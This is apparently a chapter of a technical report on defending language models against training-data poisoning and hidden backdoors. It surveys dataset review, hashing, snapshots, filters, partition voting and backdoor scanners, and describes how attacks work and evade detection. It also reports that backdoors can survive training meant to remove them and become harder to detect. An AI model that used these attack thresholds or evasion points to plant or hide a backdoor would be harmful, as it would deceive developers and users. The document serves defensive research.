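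Reading such a dataset or filtering it for suspicious words gives little assurance that it is safe, because the signal may sit in a few ordinary tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work by Schrodi and colleagues, who found the signal mainly at the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Excluding those positions from training mostly stopped the transfer, but finding them requires knowing which traits to compare. A reviewer learns more from the history of the model that wrote the data.

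### A review procedure

The review starts with a record of who wrote each example and who rated it. For imported data, the record should include the dataset's name, version and maintainer. For model-written data, it should include the model's name, the source of its weights and the instructions it received. Each contributor should have the same identifier in the instruction and rating stages, because Sanderson and colleagues' combined attack could pass separate checks of each stage.

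Next comes double rating. Rando and Tramèr suggest that one person could write the prompt and another rank the answers. A stricter rule has two people rank each pair independently and discards the pair if they disagree. Suppose honest raters agree with each other on a share $a$ of pairs, and an attacker always reverses the honest choice. An honest second rater then confirms a share $a$ of the clean pairs and $1-a$ of the poisoned ones. If poison is rare, its share of the data changes by a factor of about

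$$\frac{1-a}{a}.$$

At 95% agreement, the rule cuts the poison's share by about 95%. At 70%, it cuts that share by a little over half and also discards 30% of the honest ratings. Double rating is therefore most useful where one answer is plainly worse. It does nothing against correctly labelled poison of the kind Wan and colleagues used.

Reviewers should also sample by contributor. If 50 people each wrote 200 instruction examples and one of them planted 90 poisoned ones, a random sample of 250 from the full 10,000 would miss all 90 about 10% of the time. Reading five examples from each person also means reading 250, but would miss them all only about 5% of the time. It also groups each person's work together, which makes it easier to notice a name that recurs in their examples.

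Software can help choose which examples to read first. Wan and colleagues ranked examples by how badly a partly trained model predicted their answers, and half of the mislabelled poison was in the worst-predicted 6.3%. Removing that part and retraining cut the share of misjudged texts to 35.2% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.0%. If they had ranked the examples with a model trained for six passes instead of two, they would have had to discard 53.2% of the data to remove as much poison.

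The last measure is a cap on how many examples one contributor may supply. For the same 10,000 examples, and an attack that needs 90, the arithmetic is:

| Cap per contributor | Fewest contributors the developer needs | Accounts the attacker needs |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 50 | 1 |
| 50 | 200 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 9 |

A cap of 200 examples per person doesn't stop this attack, because one person can still supply all the poison. With a cap of 10, the attacker needs nine accounts, but the developer has to recruit a thousand people. Nine accounts are less than 1% of that workforce, so the cap helps only if extra accounts are hard to get. The developer therefore has to check that accounts belong to different people, and count each person's instruction examples and ratings together. If an attack needs only 20 examples, as in Souly and colleagues' runs at the highest learning rate, two accounts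 are enough even with a cap of 10.

Caps work better for ratings that pass through a reward model. If an attacker needs about 2,100 pairs, a cap of 50 pairs per account means they need 43 accounts. Caps don't help with model-written data, because one model may have produced the whole set. A developer can instead obtain several datasets for the same task from unrelated models. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* describes a method by Narang and colleagues that uses such datasets to keep a trait out of the answers if it appears in only a minority of the datasets. A model trained on any one of the affected datasets still learns the trait.

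## Securing a corpus before training

A developer can find out who wrote ten thousand instruction examples but not who wrote billions of web pages, so securing a pretraining corpus means checking files, pages and dates more than authors. Most available measures stop one kind of attack and do little against others.

### Fixed copies and hashes

Split-view poisoning, in which the new owner of a lapsed domain swaps the images on it, fails if everyone trains on the same stored copy. If that isn't possible, the maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash of each file, which is a short code computed from the file's bytes. Someone who later downloads a file $x'$ in place of the original $x$ keeps it only if

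$$H(x') = H(x).$$

Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash under a modern cryptographic hash function, so comparing hashes reliably catches swapped images.

Checking hashes takes little compute, but it can discard a lot of good data. Changing a single bit of a file produces an unrelated hash, so an image that the website has resized, cropped or saved in another format fails the check just as a poisoned one does. Carlini and colleagues measured how much data this would discard from a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images, for which they had the original files from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online.

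A perceptual hash stays the same when an image changes only slightly, so checking it would keep most of these images. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so the check offers little security.

Hashes are also useless if nobody checks them. Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download scripts for each of two older face datasets that came with hashes, and found that only one script per dataset checked them. LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion images, at first came with hashes of the web addresses and captions, which stay the same when an attacker replaces the image.

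Even if everyone checks a file's hash, a match only proves that the file hasn't changed since the maintainer saved it, so a file poisoned before then will still pass.

### Randomised and delayed snapshots

To frontrun a Wikipedia snapshot, an attacker must edit an article just before the snapshot program reads it. Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes that would make this timing harder to achieve or less useful.

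Wikimedia could take a snapshot by reading the articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so a malicious edit made at a random moment would be online for about $2.5/24$, or a tenth, of that period, and the snapshot would miss nearly 90% of such edits.

Taking the snapshot in random order would still make an attack less likely to succeed than it is when the attacker can time the edit. The 6.5% success rate for the timed attack was a deliberately low estimate. About a third of reversions take longer than the hour of leeway an attacker now needs, so by that measure random order would cut the success rate from about a third to a tenth. It would require little change on English Wikipedia, where a snapshot already takes nearly a day, but smaller Wikipedias would have to slow their snapshots down. An attacker with many accounts could still get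 around this defense by repeating the edit every time someone removes it.

Wikimedia could also save each article, wait a day, and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. 50% of reversions happen within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day would leave about a fifth as much vandalism as waiting five minutes. The corrections have to come from trusted editors, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text. The method works poorly for articles that few people read, and for false statements that editors don't recognise as false.

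A corpus builder can get a similar effect without Wikimedia's help by using only passages that appear in two consecutive snapshots. The resulting corpus is a few weeks less current.

### Records of origin

The rest of the web has no trusted editors and no reference copy, so a developer should at least record where each document came from. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends a cryptographically signed, append-only ledger, so that nobody can secretly change old entries. A useful entry would contain the page's address, the crawl time, a hash of the text and the version of each filter. At about 200 bytes per entry, a billion pages would need about 200 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk.

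The ledger exposes tampering by someone inside the company, because altered text no longer matches its recorded hash. It doesn't keep hostile web pages out, but if the developer later learns that a site was hostile, the ledger shows which documents came from it and which models were trained on them.

A signature proves who supplied a text, but the text may still be false. Provenance records usually cover whole pages, so a stranger's comment on a newspaper article appears under the newspaper's name.

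### Separate treatment of comments

Graf and colleagues suggest that text extraction software should treat comments separately from the rest of the page, either removing them all or filtering them more strictly. They also suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account.

Removing comments would stop the comment attack wherever the software recognised them. WordPress appears on 85.2% of the counted pages with comment systems, so a developer could cover most of these pages by handling that platform well. It also seems that the developer would lose little, because only 3.4% of sampled pages had comments. Forums and question-and-answer sites are harder, since users write almost everything on them and removing it would empty the page. An attacker could also publish their own website with the planted text as the main article.

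Nobody has tested how much poison this would remove, or how much worse a model would become without the honest comments.

### Comparing crawls over time

Another untested proposal from Graf and colleagues is to compare copies of the same page from different crawls and flag pages with new user-submitted text. This could expose a sudden campaign, but it would also flag pages with honest new comments. It also requires at least two copies of each page, and an attacker who posts slowly over several months would be hard to distinguish from ordinary users.

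A changed image is, on its own, weak evidence of poisoning. Carlini and colleagues searched LAION-400M for past split-view attacks and found that 175 million images, over 40% of the dataset, had changed within about five months of its release. Of the dataset's 5.6 million domains, 4.1 million hosted at least one changed image. The researchers examined a few thousand of the domains and found nothing malicious.

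Adding a check for a new owner flagged far fewer domains. In the dataset with the original 2018 files, only one domain with more than ten images had changed both its pictures and its owner. It belonged to a speculator who returned an advertisement for every image request. A developer could therefore reserve manual review for domains that changed owners, but this would miss an attacker who hacks a site or owned it from the start.

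A developer could also compare websites and accept a claim only if it appears on many of them, which would force an attacker to plant it on many sites. The Pravda network already publishes the same propaganda on more than a hundred sites, so the developer would need to count independent owners instead of sites. This filter would also remove facts that appear on only one site, such as the opening hours of the Velmora museum.

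### Deduplication

Deduplication removes repeated copies of a document. Developers do it mainly to avoid wasting training time, but it also stops an attacker from increasing a page's influence on the model by uploading it a thousand times.

Deduplication did not remove planted comments in Graf and colleagues' pipeline because their software compared whole documents, and the same comment under a thousand different articles produces a thousand different documents. Comparing paragraphs instead would catch exact copies of the comment, but it would also remove harmless repetition such as quotations. An attacker can still evade this check by having a language model word each copy differently.

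Deduplication might even help an attacker who words each false article differently. If a hundred sites carry the same accurate article about the clock tower and another hundred carry differently worded false ones, the software keeps one copy of the accurate article and all hundred false ones.

### Quality filters and the need for high recall

Quality filters stop crude poison, such as pages of scrambled text. Only about one in 18 pages with a planted comment passed Graf and colleagues' filters, but the filters rejected pages with honest comments almost as often. An attacker can compensate by posting about 18 times as many comments.

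Well-written falsehoods easily pass the quality classifier. In one example, Graf and colleagues added a comment denying that gravity exists in Australia, and the page's quality score was nearly 300 times the threshold for its topic. The classifier measures whether a page resembles good training text, which has little to do with whether its claims are true.

Suppose a developer has a filter designed to find poison. Its recall $R$ is the share of planted documents that it removes. If $M$ planted documents reach the filter, $M(1-R)$ get through, so keeping the number below $m$ requires

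$$R > 1 - \frac{m}{M}.$$

Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor worked with 250 documents and failed with 100. Using these two numbers as illustrations, the filter would need the following recall:

| Planted documents that reach the filter | Recall that leaves 250 | Recall that leaves 100 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 75% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99.75% | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.975% | 99.99% |

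If an attacker plants ten times as many poisoned documents, the share that the filter misses must fall to a tenth of what it was, or more of them will get through. Two filters that each catch 90% of poisoned documents will together catch 99% if their misses are independent, but in practice a fluent and plausible page is likely to pass both.

Filters with high recall also raise false alarms. Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains 10,000 planted ones, and a filter removes 99% of the planted documents and 1% of the clean ones. It removes 9,900 planted documents and about 10 million clean ones. The developer can probably do without 1% of the text, but nobody can read 10 million rejected documents to find out whether there was an attack.

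A filter with lower recall can still be worth having. At 90% recall, an attacker has to submit ten times as many documents to get the same number through, which matters if each one requires a new account or domain. The filter also helps more against general damage, where the harm depends on the share of poison in the corpus.

### Rewriting by another model

Graf and colleagues tested the effect of rewriting on documents that had passed all their filters. They split each document into paragraphs of at most 225 words, and GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, paraphrased each one in the style of Wikipedia. They planted four kinds of poison and measured how much remained:

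| Planted text | What they looked for afterwards | Documents in which it remained |
|---|---|---:|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Both trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repetition of earlier instructions after a trigger | Word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | Content of the answer | 70.0% |
| Preference for one company | The claim | 65.3% |

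Rewriting defends well against backdoors that need a strange string or exact wording. For 250 documents to survive rewriting, an attacker would need to start with about 21,000 if they contain the gibberish backdoor, but only about 380 if they contain the company preference.

The result for harmful answers is mixed. With the trigger gone, the model can no longer learn from the text to misbehave only on that trigger, but most of the harmful content is still in the corpus. Graf and colleagues did not test triggers made of ordinary text, such as the ones that worked best in Hu and colleagues' agents. These would probably survive paraphrasing more often, because a paraphrase is supposed to preserve ordinary meaning.

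The main drawback of rewriting the corpus is the added computation. By the usual estimate, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, while reading or writing a token takes about two. If a model with 7 billion weights reads and rewrites the entire corpus used to train a model with 70 billion, the rewriting adds about 7% to the computation. This addition grows in proportion to the rewriter's size.

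Rewriting also introduces risks. The rewriter reads untrusted pages, and a prompt injection in one of them could change its output. If the rewriter has a backdoor or a hidden bias, that flaw can spread through the whole corpus. Rewriting also removes nothing from the training data if the developer trains on the original pages as well.

### A guarantee from voting

None of these measures comes with a proof that a given amount of poison will fail. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides such a proof for classifiers, which choose an answer from a fixed list. The method splits the training data into $k$ parts, trains a separate model on each, and takes a vote among the models.

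A hash of each example determines which part it goes into. The assignment must depend only on the example's content. If it depended on the example's position in a list, adding a new example at the top could move all the others into different parts and change every model. Training must also be repeatable, so the same part always produces the same model.

Under these conditions, adding or deleting one example changes one part, and therefore at most one vote. Suppose answer A has $n_A$ votes and the runner-up B has $n_B$. The worst an attacker can do with one example is move a vote from A to B, which reduces A's lead by two. After $r$ such changes, A still wins if

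$$n_A - r > n_B + r, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad r < \frac{n_A - n_B}{2}.$$

If 1,000 models vote 700 to 200 for A, 249 changes can narrow the vote to 451 to 449, and A still wins. One more can tie it at 450 to 450, and the result then depends on the rule for ties. Replacing an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, so the guarantee covers only about half as many replacements. Even a unanimous vote can withstand only about $k/2$ changes.

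The operator can use the guarantee without a clean dataset for comparison. If the models are already poisoned and vote 700 to 200, removing up to 249 planted examples would not change the answer. The same holds for an input with a trigger, as long as the operator counts the votes on that input. The guarantee rules out so few planted examples as the reason for the answer, but the answer may still be wrong.

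The price is accuracy, because each model learns from only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of objects. The last column gives the largest number of added or deleted examples for which at least half of the test images were both correct and guaranteed:

| Training set | Parts | Accuracy | Changes withstood |
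|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 60,000 digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| 60,000 digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| 50,000 photographs | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| 50,000 photographs | 1,000 | 44.52% | None, as under half were correct |

Digits are easy enough to classify that a model can learn something useful from 50 examples. When the photographs were split into 1,000 parts, each model also had about 50 examples, but it was right only 23.2% of the time on average.

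*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) showed that training a separate model on each part of a dataset need not be slow if the models are made narrower as the number of parts grows. On 1.28 million images, 16 narrow models took a total of 2.9 hours to train, while one wide model took 5.3 hours. The narrow models took about six to eight times as long to answer, depending on how many images they processed at once. The paper also suggests limiting the number of parts to roughly the size of the dataset divided by the number of examples a model needs to learn the task.

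That limit is the main obstacle for large language models, which need enormous amounts of text. At 20 tokens per weight, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens suits one model with 500 billion weights. If the corpus were split into 1,000 parts, each part would suit a model with only 500 million weights. Training all 1,000 models would take only about a thousandth of the computation needed for the single large one, but models that small can't do the work expected of a large assistant, and a vote won't give them abilities they all lack. If the developer kept every model at full size, each would still see only a thousandth of the text, and every answer would require running 1,000 large models.

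Voting on free text is also awkward, because the models can each write a different acceptable sentence. They could vote on one token at a time, but then the guarantee for the whole answer is only as strong as the guarantee for the token with the closest vote.

A more sophisticated defense may not protect much better than partition voting. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible protection, if the paper's conjecture is true and the method uses the most data-efficient training available.

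The guarantee is more practical for the smaller classifiers that developers use to prepare data. It works especially well if the examples are trustworthy and only their labels might be false. Each model can then learn from all the examples without their labels, and needs only its own share of the labels. With 1,000 parts, this raised the accuracy on photographs from 44.52% to 89.02%, and at least half of the images would still be classified correctly despite 392 false labels. The method might also suit ratings of answers if the developer wrote or checked the answers, though Levine and Feizi did not test that.

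### What official texts ask for

For systems that it classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants, the EU AI Act sets rules on training data and data poisoning. Article 10 requires providers to manage how they collect data and where it comes from, and to make their datasets as free of errors as possible. Article 15 requires measures against data poisoning "where appropriate", but does not prescribe a method or a detection rate. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

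The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks and describes countermeasures, but it is voluntary and sets no legal requirements for developers.

The guidance from May 2025 is also voluntary, and more specific. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA urged defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) helped write the guidance and published the same text. Under the guidance, dataset maintainers should publish hashes and regularly check whether the listed files have changed. Downloaders should discard anything that fails the hash check, and stop a training run if the database fails its certificate check. Collectors such as Wikipedia should randomise or lengthen their snapshots.

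The guidance recommends using only authoritative sources "to the extent possible", which is hard to reconcile with pretraining on the web because it would exclude most of Common Crawl.

The most useful request in the guidance for an operator who licenses a finished model is that the developer provide assurances about its data sources and certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. A developer who missed poisoned data could still truthfully certify this, so the operator still has to test the model.

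## Testing a trained model before freezing it

A frozen model keeps any effects of poisoned data from its training. It also gets no further clean training, which slowly weakened a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If the model has a backdoor, every user is exposed to it until the operator replaces the model.

The operator should test the finished model in the format its users will see, because Hu and colleagues' backdoor rarely showed before post-training.

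### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Benchmark questions almost never contain the trigger. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models matched the clean one on standard benchmarks (58.5% against 58.3%). After post-training, the poisoned agents wrote the exact shell command requested in 11.5% of cases, and the clean agent did so in 11.9%.

Sending the model random prompts is hardly better. Suppose the trigger is a fixed sequence of five tokens and the vocabulary has 32,000. The chance that the trigger starts at a given position in random text is

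$$\frac{1}{32{,}000^5} \approx 3 \times 10^{-23}.$$

A million prompts of 1,000 tokens each have about a billion positions, so the chance that the trigger appears anywhere in them is about $3 \times 10^{-14}$.

People don't write random tokens, so the chance that a realistic test includes the trigger depends on the share $q$ of realistic prompts that contain it. The chance that none of $N$ prompts contains it is $(1-q)^N$. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a test with 10,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing it, and a 95% chance of including it at least once requires about three million prompts. A general test set would probably not include an ordinary-text trigger like the one Hu and colleagues used, but a sample of the operator's real requests and files might.

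Even a tester who happens to use the trigger may see nothing unusual. By the estimate given earlier, Hu and colleagues' largest agents misbehaved in at least 0.35% of single tries with the rare trigger. At 0.35%, a tester needs about 200 tries for a 50% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

zxsimon, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, describes a puzzle set by the trading firm Jane Street, which had trained backdoors into three models with 671 billion weights each. Contestants received the complete weights. zxsimon and a friend had an automated assistant send the models a wide variety of prompts, and the post lists this among the approaches that "didn't quite work".

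Belief manipulation has no trigger, so ordinary questions can expose it if the tester picks the right subject. To find out whether a model favours one kettle maker, a tester can ask it and an unrelated model the same questions and compare how often each recommends that maker. With about 200 independent questions, a difference of 10 percentage points is roughly two standard errors, which is enough to justify a closer look. But nobody can test every product and every disputed fact this way.

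### Outliers in internal activations

A model's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes from an input. A backdoor may produce unusual activations when its trigger is present, and a small classifier called a probe can learn to recognise them.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes with an AUROC above 99% on models that researchers had deliberately given backdoors. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random triggered input above a random ordinary one. Some of these probes were trained only on generic pairs of contrasting examples, without the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports separating triggered prompts from others with a near-perfect F1 score, which accounts for both missed triggers and false alarms. Its models had 1 and 8 billion weights and switched language after a trigger the researchers already knew.

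These tests need access to the activations and, more importantly, an input that sets off the backdoor, which the tester normally doesn't have before the freeze. Probes are therefore more useful as an alarm while the system is running, although false alarms could be a serious problem. If one request in a million contains a trigger and the probe flags 1% of ordinary requests, it raises about 10,000 false alarms for every real one.

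### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model behave abnormally. The US intelligence research agency IARPA compared it with other methods in TrojAI, a programme on hidden backdoors that began in 2019. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially on the larger models of the later phases. But it needed much more computation than looking for statistical oddities in the weights. The statistical methods worked best on small models, and only when testers had a set of reference models for comparison.

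Detectors built for images often failed on language. For large language models, Reese and colleagues call traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because there are too many possible inputs to search.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, made the search much smaller by getting the model to reveal the trigger itself. Their scanner, built at Microsoft, needs the model's weights but does no training. It works in four steps:

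1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often recite the examples that taught them the backdoor.
2. It groups similar outputs and picks out strings that recur.
3. It places pieces of these strings before ordinary prompts and scores their effect on the model.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers by more than a set amount.

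For a candidate $c$ and a set $P$ of ordinary prompts, the score in the third step is

$$L(c) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma\,A(c,p) + \delta\,E(c,p) + \zeta\,D(c,p)\big].$$

$A$ measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, $E$ how random its output is, and $D$ how probable its normal answer remains. The Greek letters are weightings. A low score suggests that the candidate is a trigger, because backdoored models tend to process a trigger separately from the rest of the prompt and then give a predictable answer that differs from their usual one.

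The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed response to a trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two rival scanners on most of the fixed-response models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's response instead of the trigger, and ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from its prompt. These are the shares of backdoored models that each one detected:

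| Model | Backdoored copies | Bullwinkel and colleagues | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Both rivals, BAIT and ICLScan, did worse than in their own papers, even though ICLScan was given the exact response to look for. The comparison comes from the developers of the winning scanner. BAIT may have run on a slightly different set, because its unrounded rates are not possible fractions of 6 or 12 models.

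The overall detection rate of 88% on fixed responses may not hold for other triggers or responses, because all 41 models had the same trigger and response and differed only in the base model and the details of fine-tuning. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. There were no false alarms in 13 trials, but the true rate could be as high as 21% at the 95% confidence level.

Suppose an operator thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has this type of backdoor. A clean scan lowers that estimate to about 0.12%. If the false-alarm rate is really 21%, a positive scan raises it from 1% to only about 4%. For a type of backdoor that the scanner can't find, a clean scan doesn't change the operator's estimate.

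The scanner may miss poison from pretraining. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning until the models had stopped improving, which favours memorisation. A model that saw 250 poisoned web pages once among billions of others may not recite any of them. The scanner's search assumes nothing about the planted behaviour, but its last step needs a measure suited to that behaviour. To detect insecure code, for example, Bullwinkel and colleagues counted security flaws in the programs the model wrote.

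Incomplete triggers often set off a backdoor too, which makes the search easier. In the smallest model, just one of the trigger's five tokens set off the behaviour about half the time. But an attacker who controls the fine-tuning could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

A tester who knows what harmful action to look for can search for the trigger that causes it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that it is a certain year. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors, but their methods failed in more realistic settings. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers, also assumes that the defender knows the attacker's objective. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which probably describes the same project, reports that some methods could flag poisoned models but none reliably found the backdoor.

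Searches in that benchmark tended to find jailbreaks instead. This approach has that problem in general, because clean models also misbehave on some inputs. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural Trojans" and give the example of an image classifier that has learned to associate cows with grass. Finding a harmful input therefore doesn't show that anyone planted it, though the weakness is still worth fixing.

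### Comparison with a reference model

If a clean model is available, a tester can look for prompts on which the suspect model computes something different. Two models normally differ in many harmless ways, so Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, first train the reference to imitate the suspect. They use around 10,000 ordinary prompts, which are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour and not its backdoor. They then score each test prompt $x$ by the remaining difference in activations, added up over the layers $l$:

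$$s(x) = \sum_l \big\lVert h_l^{\text{reference}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert.$$

The method requires the weights of both models and enough computing power for a short training run. Testers do not need to know the exact trigger, because prompts on related subjects also score highly. For example, one test model had a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and prompts close to that trigger also scored highly.

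Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts by this score and measured whether the groups most relevant to the backdoor came near the top. On that measure, a perfect top ten gets 1 and a random order gets about 0.01 to 0.02. The results for eight backdoored models ranged from 0.30 to 0.80. The test prompts may have made high results easier to get, since they included a few groups close to the triggers that the researchers had specified by hand.

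The ranking helps an operator choose which groups to inspect, but it doesn't provide a detection rate or show how often the method would raise a false alarm. A clean model also has a highest-scoring group, so someone has to decide whether that group's score is evidence of poisoning.

*BackFlush* (2026) proposes another comparison, based on the observation that a model with one backdoor learns a second one faster. The tester presents an invented trigger and response to the suspect model and a clean model, then checks whether the suspect already predicts the response better.

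Both methods depend on the reference being clean. That is a reasonable assumption if someone tampered with a copy of a known model, as in most of these experiments, but a much weaker one for poison in pretraining data. If two developers trained on the same poisoned pages from Common Crawl, both models may have the same backdoor, and comparing them could fail to reveal it.

### Tracing behaviour to training examples

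Once a tester has found a suspicious answer, the developer can ask which training examples made it more likely. Let $g_x$ be the direction in which a training passage $x$ pushed the weights, and $g_b$ the direction that would make the bad answer $b$ more probable. One training step of size $\eta$ on the passage changes the log-probability of the bad answer by about

$$\Delta \log p(b) \approx \eta\; g_b \cdot g_x.$$

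In principle, ranking passages by this product could find poison that a text search would miss, such as the passages in Bouaziz and colleagues' experiment.

Tracing requires the training corpus as well as the weights, so a customer who licenses a model can't do it. It also takes a lot of computation, because the developer has to calculate a direction for every passage, and these directions change as training proceeds. Tracing starts from behaviour that somebody has already noticed, so it has no detection rate for unknown backdoors.

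People who don't have the corpus can use the first step of Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner as a partial substitute for it. The researchers collected 6,120 outputs from 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini and compared them with the fine-tuning data. The training examples that the outputs matched most often all contained the trigger.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Even future tests that query a model cannot be relied on to find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed how a dishonest trainer could hide a backdoor using cryptography. The trainer gives the model a check for a valid digital signature, and only the holder of a secret key can produce inputs that pass it. Without breaking the signature scheme, someone who can query the model but not inspect it has no practical way to find an input on which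 it differs from the clean version.

In certain models that learn from randomly generated features, a trainer who secretly controls the random numbers can plant a backdoor that even someone with the weights and the training data cannot detect.

Both results rely on standard cryptographic assumptions and assume that the trainer is the attacker. They are a good reason not to rely on testing a model trained by an untrusted company. They don't show that an outsider could hide a backdoor equally well by publishing web pages, because the outsider controls neither the finished weights nor the random numbers.

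Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that poisoning can't achieve this kind of secrecy if the secret enters training only through labels, meaning which examples carry the bad response. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if an input $x$ is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker supplies a sample $S$ of inputs labelled by $V$, and training produces a model. Define

$$h_S(x) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the model trained on } S \text{ misbehaves on } x,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

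If the backdoor works, $h_S$ agrees with $V$ on nearly every input. The model has therefore learned the secret rule from examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by repeating the training. An attacker can't plant a rule this way if it is too hard to learn from examples.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. With an easy secret rule, the poisoned models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered the rule with 85–93% accuracy. With a hard rule, both sets of models stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing.

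The argument is of limited use to the defender because it assumes a supply of triggered examples, which a tester lacks before the freeze. Kaneko tried to get them by trigger inversion, using the known bad response as a guide. This worked for triggers that required a few strings to appear together, but most runs failed when the trigger required ten. The proof also does not cover training text computed from the secret itself, as in Bouaziz and colleagues' method.

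### Downloaded weights

An operator who downloads a model has to consider tampering with the file as well as poisoned training data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model file, which can run as soon as someone loads the model, from a backdoor in the weights. A malware scanner can look for the code, but it can't tell a backdoor from ordinary weights.

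Hashes and signatures protect weights as they do datasets, with the same limit. A publisher who unknowingly trained on poisoned pages will sign the poisoned model, and every check will pass. A hash from somewhere other than the download page is safer, because an attacker who replaces the file could also replace a hash displayed beside it.

One advantage of downloading a model's weights is that the operator can scan them for backdoors directly. Scanners like Bullwinkel and colleagues' need the model files, so an operator who uses a model through a vendor's online service has to ask the vendor to run the tests and report which kinds of backdoor they covered.

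If a test finds a backdoor, the operator should be wary of freezing a repaired copy. Reese and colleagues report that no method removes a backdoor with certainty while preserving the model's normal performance. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues in which training against the bad behaviour made backdoors harder to detect. A repaired model can therefore pass the test that originally revealed the backdoor and still be unsafe.

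The operator should record the hash of the model file that passed the tests and check that the deployed file has the same hash. Fine-tuning or compressing the model afterward changes its weights, so the resulting model needs its own test.

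## Freezing the base and choosing where later data go

After the tested model is deployed, users keep supplying corrections, preferences and documents, and the operator has to decide where to put them. Keeping them out of the weights gives a protection the operator can prove, but it covers less than people tend to assume.

### Why the shared weights stay clean

The earlier formula for a system's answer simplifies to

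$$y = F(w, q, s),$$

where $w$ stands for the frozen weights, $q$ for the user's question, and $s$ for the stored text that the software fetches to go with it. The formula treats random choices as fixed, so the same three inputs always give the same answer. A search program $R$ selects $s$ from the store $D$, usually by taking the $k$ records that score highest for the question, so $s = R(q, D)$.

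Adding a record $d$ to the store does not change $w$, so claim A holds as long as the operator does not train the shared weights. The operator can confirm at any time that the weights are unchanged by checking the model file's hash.

The formula also limits which answers can change. If $d$ scores lower than the $k$ records that the search already returns for $q$, then

$$R(q, D \cup \{d\}) = R(q, D),$$

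and the answer to $q$ is exactly what it was before. If $d$ scores higher, it enters $s$ and pushes out one other record. When Marta adds a line about the number 12 bus to the shared store, a passenger who asks about ferries gets the same answer as the day before. Deleting her line turns the store back into $D$, and the answers about the bus go back to what they were.

A training step, by contrast, changes weights that the model uses for every question, so it can change any answer. The operator can't undo the step by reversing it afterward, because every later step started from the changed weights. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) call it infeasible to remove data from a model after training, but say a record deleted from a store is "guaranteed not to contribute" to any prediction.

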